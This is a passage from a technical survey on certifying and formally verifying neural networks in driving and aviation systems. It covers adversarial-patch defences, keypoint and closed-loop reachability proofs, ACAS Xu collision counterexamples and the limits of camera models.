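|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network | with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The improvement is large, and the guarantee is unchanged because the training does not alter the defence. But an undefended ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly, so the best certified system makes about eight times as many errors on clean signs. The patches in the last column targeted the network without its defence. Against the most damaging possible patch, the last system's accuracy is between 60.0% and 85.7%. The team trained each network once and added all the patches digitally.

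PatchCleanser needs at least 36 runs per image and sometimes hundreds, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a single round of masks and a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Exactly six of its masks cover any given patch. When the answers disagree, the defence returns a class that has exactly six votes, or the majority class if there is none. An attacker seems able to exploit this rule by leaving the right answer on one copy where the patch is still visible and turning all the other such copies to a single wrong class. The right class would then have seven votes, and the wrong class would win as the majority. The 75.5% is therefore doubtful as a guarantee of the right label. The reduction in computation is also doubtful, because the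 paper's own formula gives 1,176 masked copies for this setting.

### Certifying an image on the road

Saxena and colleagues' certificates are for test images with known labels and no patch. On the road, the correct label is unknown and the image may contain a patch. A car could check whether the network gives every masked copy the same label as the unmasked image, but if a patch has fooled the network, the copy in which a mask covers the patch will get a different label. Masking defences of this kind therefore cannot certify any image that an attacker has successfully altered, even when they recover the right label.

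Zhou and colleagues' method, MRCert, applies up to four masks at once. It first uses pairs of masks to test whether the image seems altered. If so, it looks for a single mask under which the network's answer stays the same whatever further masks it adds, which suggests that this mask has removed the patch. In a test on ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, MRCert certified 35.1% of the images that had fooled the network. PatchCURE, a leading masking defence, certified none. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, MRCert certified 24.8%.

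The ability to certify attacked images reduces the share of clean images that can be certified. At the larger patch size, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. MRCert took 34 hours to certify the ImageNet validation set on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds for each of its 50,000 images. Its guarantee assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the stated size, and protects only the answer the network would have given without the patch, which may be wrong.

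### Guaranteeing an alarm

A weaker guarantee is that the system will either classify the sign correctly or raise an alarm. HiCert, described in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), makes 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. It raises an alarm if the network labels any copy differently from the unmasked image, or if its confidence in any copy is below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean image if the network's confidence is below τ for every masked copy it mislabels.

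Covering the patch always recreates one of the clean image's masked copies. If that copy had the right label, the alarm sounds because the label differs from the attacker's, and if it had a wrong one, the alarm sounds because its confidence is too low.

On German traffic signs with a 2% patch, HiCert certified 91.7% of images at τ = 0.8, compared with 74.3% for a version that checks only for differing labels. But a higher threshold produces more false alarms, and at τ = 1 the method would certify every image by raising an alarm on all of them. On ImageNet, false alarms rose from 16.0% of correctly classified images to 48.6% at τ = 0.8. The published figures imply a similar rate of about 45% on traffic signs. A driver-assistance system that raises alarms on nearly half of all ordinary signs would be hard to use, so the 91.7% is not directly comparable with the 60.0% for PatchCleanser. HiCert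 took 0.16 seconds per image, and a version with fewer masks took 0.02 seconds.

### Object detectors

All these defences are for classifying images that contain one main object, but a car must first find the objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier surveys of defences, only one of which covered object detection.

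*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee against patches that hide objects. The defence draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 partial images. Any line that misses the patch has the whole patch on one side, so blanking that side removes it. The defence runs an ordinary detector on every partial image and on the full one, then merges duplicate boxes. Running the defence does not require the patch's size or shape, but proving the guarantee for a particular object does.

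The table shows the share of objects that no patch covering 1% of the image can hide when the detector is YOLOR. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. At the settings used, the detector found 80% of objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images.

| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
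| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row covers an attacker who can put a sticker on a stop sign. In that row too, the test counts an object as found if the detector's box overlaps any part of it. With two patches of half the size, the certified share for patches on the object fell to 5.1% on a sample of VOC images. The 120 extra runs also take a lot of computation, but Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics cards and other optimisations could process 25 VOC images a second.

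The guarantee does not cover false objects. ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes from the full image and adds more from the partial images, so a patch that the detector misclassifies as a stop sign can still produce a box. Ma and colleagues' tests on two production cars suggest that creating false objects is the easier attack in practice.

### Brightness, rotation and camera position

When a cloud passes over the sun, the pixels in an image change together, and a single number b, the change in brightness, can describe much of the effect. The image x becomes x + b. A certificate for independent changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel covers brightness shifts of up to 8 steps, but it must also hold for many patterns that no cloud could produce. A verifier that checks only changes in b can often certify a wider range of brightness shifts. It can also split that range into intervals and check each one.

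Smoothing benefits in the same way. Suppose the developer shifts the brightness of the whole image by one random amount, with σ equal to 20 steps, instead of adding separate noise to each value. If p is 0.99, the formula gives a radius of 46 steps, compared with 2.7 per value in the earlier example. This calculation ignores pixels that reach pure black or white, where shifts no longer add up exactly. The wider guarantee covers only uniform shifts, so it does not apply to an attacker who alters individual pixels.

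Rotation changes pixels less regularly. Turning a 32 by 32 image by one degree moves the midpoint of each side by 0.28 pixels. If a sharp boundary between black and white runs through that point, the pixel there can change by about 71 brightness steps. A certificate for independent changes of 8 steps therefore doesn't cover even a one-degree turn. Verifiers can instead divide the range of angles into narrow slices, calculate bounds on every pixel's value within each slice, and propagate those bounds through the network.

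Moving the camera is harder still, because it can reveal hidden surfaces that no formula can recover from the original image. A proof then needs a model of how the scene produces an image, and it holds only if that model is accurate. Luo and Liu cite work on aircraft landing that takes this approach. Researchers can also describe fog and darkness with a few numbers, as they have done for steering networks.

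### Verifying landmarks jointly

Some perception networks locate landmarks, or keypoints, from which software calculates an object's position and orientation. Luo and Liu's March 2026 method verifies a network that locates 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For each keypoint, it produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the location.

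Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own allowed error and checked it separately. But the calculated position depends on all the keypoints together, and errors can cancel out. Suppose two keypoints have vertical errors h₁ and h₂ and horizontal errors w₁ and w₂, and the task requires

−1 ≤ h₁ + w₁ + h₂ + w₂ ≤ 1.

If the first keypoint moves one pixel to the right and the second moves one pixel to the left, the sum is 0, which is acceptable. Limits set separately for each keypoint must be safe in every combination, so they exclude many such cases. In Luo and Liu's example, the first keypoint may move one pixel sideways, but the second cannot move at all.

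The joint method first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the allowed images. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which have linear constraints and some whole-number variables, then searches this set for heatmaps whose peaks break the joint limit. If there are none, the property holds. Otherwise the result is "unknown". Before the solver runs, the method saves time by discarding pixels that cannot be the peak. In one group of tests, this cut the average number of yes-or-no variables from 94,200 to 53.

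The disturbance set consists of all mixtures of the original image and one or more altered versions. These are slightly lighter and slightly darker versions for brightness, and copies with a person or vehicle pasted in for objects. The table shows the share of images verified at four tolerances for the aeroplane's orientation. Tolerances for position shrink in proportion, starting from 4, 4 and 20 metres in the three directions. "Testing" is the share of images for which 100 random samples from the disturbance set all met the limit.

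| Disturbance and method | 10° | 5° | 2° | 1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±2 steps, separate | 54.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness ±2 steps, joint | 99.0% | 100% | 63.7% | 7.2% |
| Brightness ±2 steps, testing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Four objects over the aeroplane, separate | 31.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four objects over the aeroplane, joint | 51.6% | 46.8% | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Four objects over the aeroplane, testing | 100% | 100% | 89.0% | 67.9% |

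Checking the keypoints jointly produces proofs at tolerances where checking them separately produces none. At 1°, however, the gap between 7.2% and 88.6% leaves most images undecided. On a server with eight graphics cards, the method averaged 66 seconds per image for brightness at the 10° tolerance and 231 seconds for the four objects. The proofs cover only the keypoints, and Luo and Liu use an approximation to convert tolerances for the aeroplane's position and orientation into limits on keypoint errors.

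The disturbance sets are narrower than their names suggest. A passing cloud can change brightness by far more than two steps out of 255. The "four objects" set mixes four pictures, each with one object, in proportions that add up to 100%. A mixture can show two objects in different places, each half transparent, but the set contains no image with both fully visible. It also contains no image of a person standing halfway between two tested positions, so the certificate does not cover someone walking from one to the other.

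## Verifying a neural controller together with the vehicle it steers

The safety of a neural steering controller depends on the whole closed loop of controller, vehicle and sensors. A certificate for the network limits how far one output can move when one image changes, but a car acts on many outputs in a row, and each one moves the car and so changes the next image. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of 0.84 degrees shifts a typical car sideways by less than a centimetre in a fifth of a second. If the error lasts 1.85 seconds, a car that started in the middle of its lane crosses the edge. A much larger error in a single frame may do no harm, because the network can steer back once the car has drifted.

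### Computing reachable sets

In the simplest closed loop, the controller receives the vehicle's position and speed as numbers and doesn't have to work them out from images. If s_t is the state at step t, C is the controller and f describes the vehicle's motion, then

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, C(s_t)).

A verifier begins with a set of possible starting states, R_0. For each step, it computes a set R_{t+1} that contains every state the vehicle can reach from R_t. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, such as a collision, a vehicle that starts anywhere in R_0 will stay safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed.

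An emergency-braking problem from Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, can serve as an example. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, and a network chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1. Every 0.05 seconds,

d becomes d − 0.05v, and v becomes v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

Suppose the car starts 20 to 21 metres from the obstacle, at 10 to 10.5 metres per second. The verifier then repeats three operations:

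1. Use bound propagation to find the range of commands the network can give anywhere in this set, say 0.4 to 0.6.
2. Put all the ranges into the equations of motion. The new distance is 19.475 to 20.5 metres, and the new speed is 9.71 to 10.27 metres per second.
3. Take these ranges as the starting set for the next step.

The new set is a box of ranges, and it includes states that the car cannot reach. A car can be at 19.475 metres only if it started at 20 metres and 10.5 metres per second, so its speed must be at least 10.21 metres per second. But the box also includes that distance with a speed of 9.71. The next step starts from the whole box, including these unreachable states, and adds more of them.

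Bounding the vehicle's state and the controller's output separately can make a proof fail over many steps. Suppose a car's sideways offset from the lane centre is y, and the controller's output is u = −0.5y, so the new offset, y + u, is half the old one. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within a millimetre after ten steps. A verifier that bounds y and u separately places u between −0.5 and 0.5 metres at the first step, and the new offset between −1.5 and 1.5 metres. The bound grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 metres after ten.

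Verifiers can limit this growth by writing each new state as a function of the starting state, which in this example gives the exact answer, y/2. They can also split the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately, analyse several steps at once, or work backwards from the unsafe states.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

Each property that Katz and colleagues proved for the prototype ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks concerns a single piece of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether aircraft that follow the advice stay apart. They found that the aircraft can come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

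Their assumptions favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each instruction at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Bak and Tran worked backwards:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into about 1.27 million small sets.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to points on a grid and run the network at each point. Keep only the points where it gives the advice that leads to the collision.
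4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the set unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

Because the inputs are rounded, the method only has to run the networks on a finite number of them and doesn't need bound propagation. But a proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. Counterexamples don't have this limitation, since anyone can replay them on the original networks.

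The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the original networks failed from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, collisions were still possible. The proof also has a gap because it checks positions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

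Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there was about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, the aircraft using the system flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any collision, while the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

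In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had earlier verified two simpler open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Bak and Tran describe a proof for HorizontalCAS that fixed the two aircraft speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their own method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same speeds in about a minute. A proof that covers one pair of speeds can therefore miss failures elsewhere in the full range, as it does for these networks.

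### What the tools can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests verification tools on neural controllers in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools and 12 problems. Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and none uses a camera. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof, with a dash where the tool reported no result.

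| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | no proof |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Small drone holding its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | – | – | no proof |

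The car-following problem is the closest to driving. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the tools must prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. All four succeeded, but the proof covers a narrow set of starting conditions, in which the following car is travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the other car is 79 to 100 metres ahead.

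Spacecraft docking shows how over-approximation grows. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds. For the drone, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each dimension. Training the robot's controller on sets of states instead of single states made CORA's proof about 180 times faster, so part of the difficulty comes from how developers train the controller.

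Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse a result. One VerticalCAS problem requires an aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below another. An aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second does so if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst. For a pendulum, three tools proved that a controller updating 20 times a second meets its target. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously and found a failure.

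Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some of them. Tools can now often verify controllers with a few inputs over short periods, but they can't yet verify the networks in a car.

### Camera models with known error or geometry

When a camera feeds the controller, the loop contains another function, P, which maps the vehicle's state to an image:

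s_{t+1} = f(s_t, C(P(s_t))).

There is no exact formula for P on a real road, so every proof needs a substitute.

The simplest way to model perception is to leave out the image and assume that perception reports the true state plus an error of limited size. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For each starting state, their method computes how close the worst sequence of errors could bring the vehicle to a failure. It is less conservative than methods that pass boxes of possible states from step to step, because it computes the dangerous states directly, but with a neural controller it still needs bounds on the network's output. They applied it to an aircraft taxiing along a runway and to a rover.

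The guarantee holds only if the error stays within the assumed limit. Lin and colleagues note that the limit can always be set large enough to include every error that occurs in use, but with an attacker, nobody knows how large it must be. If perception can miss a vehicle altogether, most traffic situations could not be proved safe under a limit that allowed for such an error.

Geometry gives a more exact model of simple scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides an image into separate objects, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it. The system's state determines how far each object moves or turns. The method bounds every pixel of each object over a range of states, reassembles the scene, and passes the pixel bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

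This gives a true outer bound on where the system can go, provided the scene consists of those objects moving in those ways. Bounding the possible images took 4 to 26 seconds for colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps but loosened over time, and they tended to be looser for larger images. The method of Estornell and colleagues also requires a known state and a scene that divides cleanly into objects, so it suits a simulator much better than a street with trees, shadows and other traffic.

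### Image generators and world models

A learned model can generate more complicated scenes. Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator receives the vehicle's state and some random numbers, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. A proof has to cover a range of these random numbers. Because they have no physical meaning, nobody can say which weather or lighting the range represents.

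In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) predict what the camera sees using a world model without random inputs, so each state produces exactly one image. They train this network to reproduce the pixels that most influence the controller and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. Across four control problems, the range of possible outcomes was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

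Vision was still the main source of over-approximation. The camera model and the controller network together caused 67% to 78% of it on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. In the braking problem, a car travelling at 6 to 6.4 metres per second starts 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle, and the starting set also includes different brake strengths. With a time limit of 800 seconds, Geng and colleagues reached a definite result for 44% of this set. Because each state has only one image, the certificate doesn't cover variation in lighting.

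The September 2026 model from Akinwande and colleagues reintroduces variation through additional inputs that people can interpret. These are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. They applied their verification method to the braking problem described earlier, using images of 32 by 32 pixels, starting distances of up to 60 metres and starting speeds of up to 30 metres per second. They divided these starting states into a grid of 10,000 cells.

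| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | earlier method (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 3,867 new proofs for the GAN, 2,208 came from following the reachable sets forwards and 1,105 from working backwards from the unsafe states. For the colour model, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells.

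Most of the failures, which occur in 35% of cells, are unavoidable. At the maximum deceleration of 7.93 metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. No controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. A cell also counts as a failure if any state in it fails, so the network seems to brake nearly as well as is physically possible.

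The completed proof relies on a weak camera model, a greyscale GAN whose images scored 0.45 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical structure. The colour world model scored 0.82, but the proof that uses it is unfinished. That proof also uses a simplified perception network. Within 10 GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with this network, but only 10 with a network of the type and size in the original benchmark. The simplified network's distance estimates are less than half as accurate.

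Both world-model teams state that their guarantees apply only to the modelled camera, and neither has a formal bound on how far it differs from a real one. They measured the difference on sample images, which can show that the model is usually close to the real camera but not that it always is. The models also learn from ordinary scenes, so they do not generate stickers or projected patterns unless a developer adds them. Without those additions, a proof that the car brakes for every modelled image does not cover printed attacks.

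### Probabilities for each driving condition

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, avoid modelling images by measuring how often perception is wrong. They collect a separate set of images for each condition and count the network's answers. If the network gives answer y in C_e(s, y) of the images taken in state s under condition e, its probability is

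α_e(s)(y) = C_e(s, y) / Σ_{y′} C_e(s, y′).

Separate counts for each condition matter because a single average can hide large differences. TaxiNet, a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

Combining these probabilities with the controller and the vehicle's motion gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. The method can then join conditions in sequence. If a bright stretch has a 1% chance of error and the dark stretch after it has a 2% chance from every state, the total chance of error is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.98%. The full calculation tracks the state in which the vehicle enters each stretch. Other rules bound the total when the order of the conditions is unknown in advance.

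This works with a perception network of any size because it doesn't examine the weights. However, it gives only a probability of error, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the images used to produce it. It also assumes that images are independent of one another once the state is known. If a dark image gave a wrong heading 46% of the time, independently of the last, ten wrong answers in a row would happen about once in 2,300 sequences. Errors tend to cluster in neighbouring images, as they do for monitors, so such runs may be far more common. An attacker who alters every frame completely violates the independence assumption.

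### A steering study from September 2026

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher's distilled steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, provide a rare comparison of certificates with actual driving, although only in a simulator. For both a highway and an arterial road in a town, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images only and another on clear images plus images with fog, night and low sun. The networks control only the steering, while the car keeps a constant 20 miles per hour.

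For each recorded position p on the route, the team produced a clear image and an image of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun. Every blend of the two is

x_p(s) = x_p,clear + s · (x_p,condition − x_p,clear), with s from 0 to 1.

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the condition has its full strength. The team first tried a standard formula for fog. It produced images that looked reasonably similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly, so its response did not predict how it would steer in the simulator's fog.

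At each position, the team divided the range of s into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound the steering in each part. The arterial road had 133 positions. Let Δ_p(s) be the difference between the steering for the blended image and the steering for the clear one. The team averaged Δ_p(s) over the route, letting s vary between positions, and certified a network if no choice of s values could push the average beyond a tolerance in either direction.

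### Deriving the steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has a margin of (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on each side. This is the permitted cross-track error, CTE. For a car with wheelbase L and speed v, a small constant steering error Δδ turns the car at a rate of about vΔδ/L. After t seconds, the heading is wrong by vΔδt/L, and the car moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up this sideways movement over T seconds gives

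y(T) = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

Setting y(T) equal to the margin and dividing by the maximum steering angle, δmax, gives the tolerance as a share of full steering:

2L · CTE / (v²T²δmax) = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85² × 1.222) = 0.0120.

Here L is 3.005 metres, v is 8.94 metres per second, T is 1.85 seconds and δmax is 70 degrees, or 1.222 radians. The tolerance corresponds to a steering angle of 0.84 degrees. At 30 metres per second, a more typical highway speed, the same formula would give only 0.07 degrees.

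### Certificates compared with driving

Ghalan and colleagues tested each network for three laps with each condition at full strength. The table shows the car's largest distance from the lane centre, or that the car left its lane, followed by the verification result. It omits clear weather, where the difference from the clear image is zero by definition.

| Training | Condition | Highway | Arterial road |
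|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused |
| Clear only | Night | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Clear only | Low sun | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| All conditions | Fog | 0.11 m, certified | 0.59 m, refused |
| All conditions | Night | 0.26 m, certified | 0.30 m, refused |
| All conditions | Low sun | 0.16 m, certified | 0.67 m, certified |

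No certified network left its lane, and verification agreed with driving in 10 of the 12 cases. Both disagreements involved the same arterial network, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but failed certification for both conditions. Its average steering error stayed within the tolerance at any constant strength of fog or darkness, but reached 1.18 times the tolerance for fog and 1.21 times for night when the strength could vary from position to position. Specific combinations of images produced these errors, so loose bounds didn't cause the failed certifications. The laps never included such a combination because each lap used one strength throughout.

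The error could also be larger at intermediate strengths than at full strength. For the arterial network trained only on clear images, the average error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Verifying only at full strength would have certified the network in both cases. The team has not yet driven the car at these intermediate strengths.

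With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, running the network on 1,330 images would find the worst combination for this criterion. The criterion is an average and each strength varies independently, so that combination is the worst strength at each position. This avoids driving all 10¹³³ combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues stress are far too many to drive. CROWN adds a guarantee for all the strengths between those ten.

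### Does the certificate predict safe driving?

The bound on each steering output is sound for the blended images. The step from that bound to safe driving is much less secure.

The arterial network trained on clear images left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, although its average error in those conditions was well within the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the larger errors at intermediate strengths of fog and sun, but the car drove only at full strength. The network was therefore rightly rejected in verification, but the errors that led to its rejection cannot explain why it left its lane. The same seems true of low sun on the highway, where the average error exceeded the tolerance only when the strength varied along the route.

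Averaging is one likely cause. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the arterial average covers more than three minutes of driving. For example, fog might cause an error of ten times the tolerance at five consecutive positions, which the car takes about eight seconds to pass, and have no effect elsewhere. The average over all 133 positions would be 0.38 times the tolerance, so the network would pass, even though the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds if nothing corrected the error. Errors to the left and right can also cancel out in the average, even when each is large enough to cause a crash. The team had tried using the single worst image instead, but this test rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over each stretch of about two seconds would match the derivation better, but would need images from more closely spaced positions.

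The value of T is another weak point. The team fitted it to the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, rather than measuring it as a reaction time. Agreement on the highway is therefore partly built in. The arterial road is the only independent test, and four of its six cases agree. The highway results stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of T, but some arterial results are much more sensitive. The tolerance depends on 1/T², so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the error at s = 0.41 back within it. At 1.68 seconds, the combinations that led to the two refusals of the cleanly driving network would also be within the tolerance.

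The derivation also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane. On the arterial road in clear weather, the network trained on clear images strayed by up to 0.42 metres, which left 0.25 metres of the 0.668-metre margin for any error from fog. The certified network in low sun used the entire margin. The team also distilled 16 more networks for the arterial road and tested them over 83 laps against a stricter standard, and none passed.

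All the images come from recorded positions on the route. Once a steering error moves the car sideways or turns it, the camera's view changes, and the team computed no bound for the new view. The network might steer the car back, or its error might grow. A reachable-set calculation would include these new positions, but it would need a camera model that covers them.

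## What formal verification cannot settle

A proof about a driving network can be correct even if the car is unsafe. In the steering study, the certificate was sound for the blended images, but the property it proved was a poor measure of whether the car would stay in its lane. Every proof also depends on a description of the possible inputs, often on a model of the camera and the road, and on software that works as the mathematics assumes.

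### Choosing the disturbance set

A guarantee covers only the disturbances in its set, and the sets that verifiers handle most often suit roads badly. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a pixel-wise set large enough to contain a night scene also contains images that no camera could form. If a white lane marking has a brightness of 200 out of 255 by day and 60 at night, a set that covers both must let each pixel change by at least 140. But a plain grey image, with every pixel at 127, differs from any other image by at most 128 per pixel, so it belongs to the set around every frame. If the car must steer left on one frame and right on another, certifying both would require the network to output both angles for the grey image, which is impossible however good the verifier is.

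A better approach is to describe a disturbance by its cause, as Ghalan and colleagues did by blending a clear image with a foggy one. Blending requires two images from exactly the same camera position, which in practice means using a simulator. The team considered a public collection of paired photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but the photographs in each pair come from separate drives and differ in viewpoint and scenery. They dropped rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, which a blend of two images cannot represent. The resulting certificates cover fog, night and low sun separately, so none covers fog at night.

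Some input sets used in verification are much smaller than their names suggest. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition tests image classifiers against camera movement. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements it allows. A car at 30 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. Such small movements are acceptable in a benchmark meant for comparing tools, but a developer could truthfully describe a network that passed as "verified against camera motion".

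Attackers can also use input changes outside the set the developer chose to verify. A certificate for changes in brightness does not cover a sticker, and a certificate for one sticker does not cover two. Developers can verify more sets, but only for kinds of attack that someone has already thought of.

The required output can also be wrong. Ghalan and colleagues compare the network's steering in fog with its steering on the clear image, so a network that steered towards the kerb in both would pass. They therefore checked clear-weather driving separately. For a classifier, a person supplies the correct label for each test image, and the proof covers only images close to that one. Developers train networks largely because nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. They can avoid the problem by stating the requirement in physical terms, such as "the car stops before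 the obstacle", but the proof then needs a model of what the camera will record.

### How wrong can the camera model be?

The learned camera models used in closed-loop proofs have no formal bound on their error. Even a fairly loose bound would be very useful. If the braking command for the real image never differed from the command for the modelled image by more than η, the verifier could add ±η to every command, and its proof would also hold for the real camera. In Akinwande and colleagues' braking problem, an η of 0.1 changes the deceleration by at most 0.54 metres per second squared. For a car braking fully from 20 metres per second, this increases the stopping distance from 25.2 to 27.1 metres, which a manufacturer could accept.

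Establishing η is the hard part. Geng and colleagues train their camera model to keep this difference small, but training reduces the average difference, and a proof requires a bound on the maximum. Testing cannot establish the maximum either. If none of 10,000 random images exceeds η, up to 0.03% of all images could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that would be about one bad image every three minutes. A single bad image would rarely matter, but bad images tend to come in runs, and an attacker may be able to produce them on purpose.

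Counterexamples found in a learned model are easier to carry over to the real system than proofs, because a developer can replay them there. Akinwande and colleagues cite robotics research in which failures found in a world model also occurred in reality. For now, learned camera models may be more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none.

### The size of driving networks

Verified controllers are far smaller than recent driving networks. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives in a simulator and explains its decisions. SimLingo's language component alone has about half a billion parameters. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, another vision-language driving model, has about 10 billion.

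| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype (each network) | aircraft advice from five numbers | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers in the 2026 competition | classifying 32 × 32 images | 68,000–76,000 |
| Perception networks in the braking problem | judging distance in 32 × 32 images | 98,000–1.73 million |
| SimLingo, language component only | driving and explanation | about 500 million |
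| Alpamayo-R1 | driving and explanation | about 10 billion |

The largest perception network in the braking problem is nearly 300 times smaller than SimLingo's language component, and Akinwande and colleagues could verify it only very slowly. A network's design also affects how quickly it can be verified. Within 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells of starting states with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, but only 55 with a network of 112,000 parameters that uses attention, the main operation in language models. Generating language adds another difficulty because each word affects the next. If a verifier's bounds leave two possible words at each of 20 positions, it has about a million possible sentences to check.

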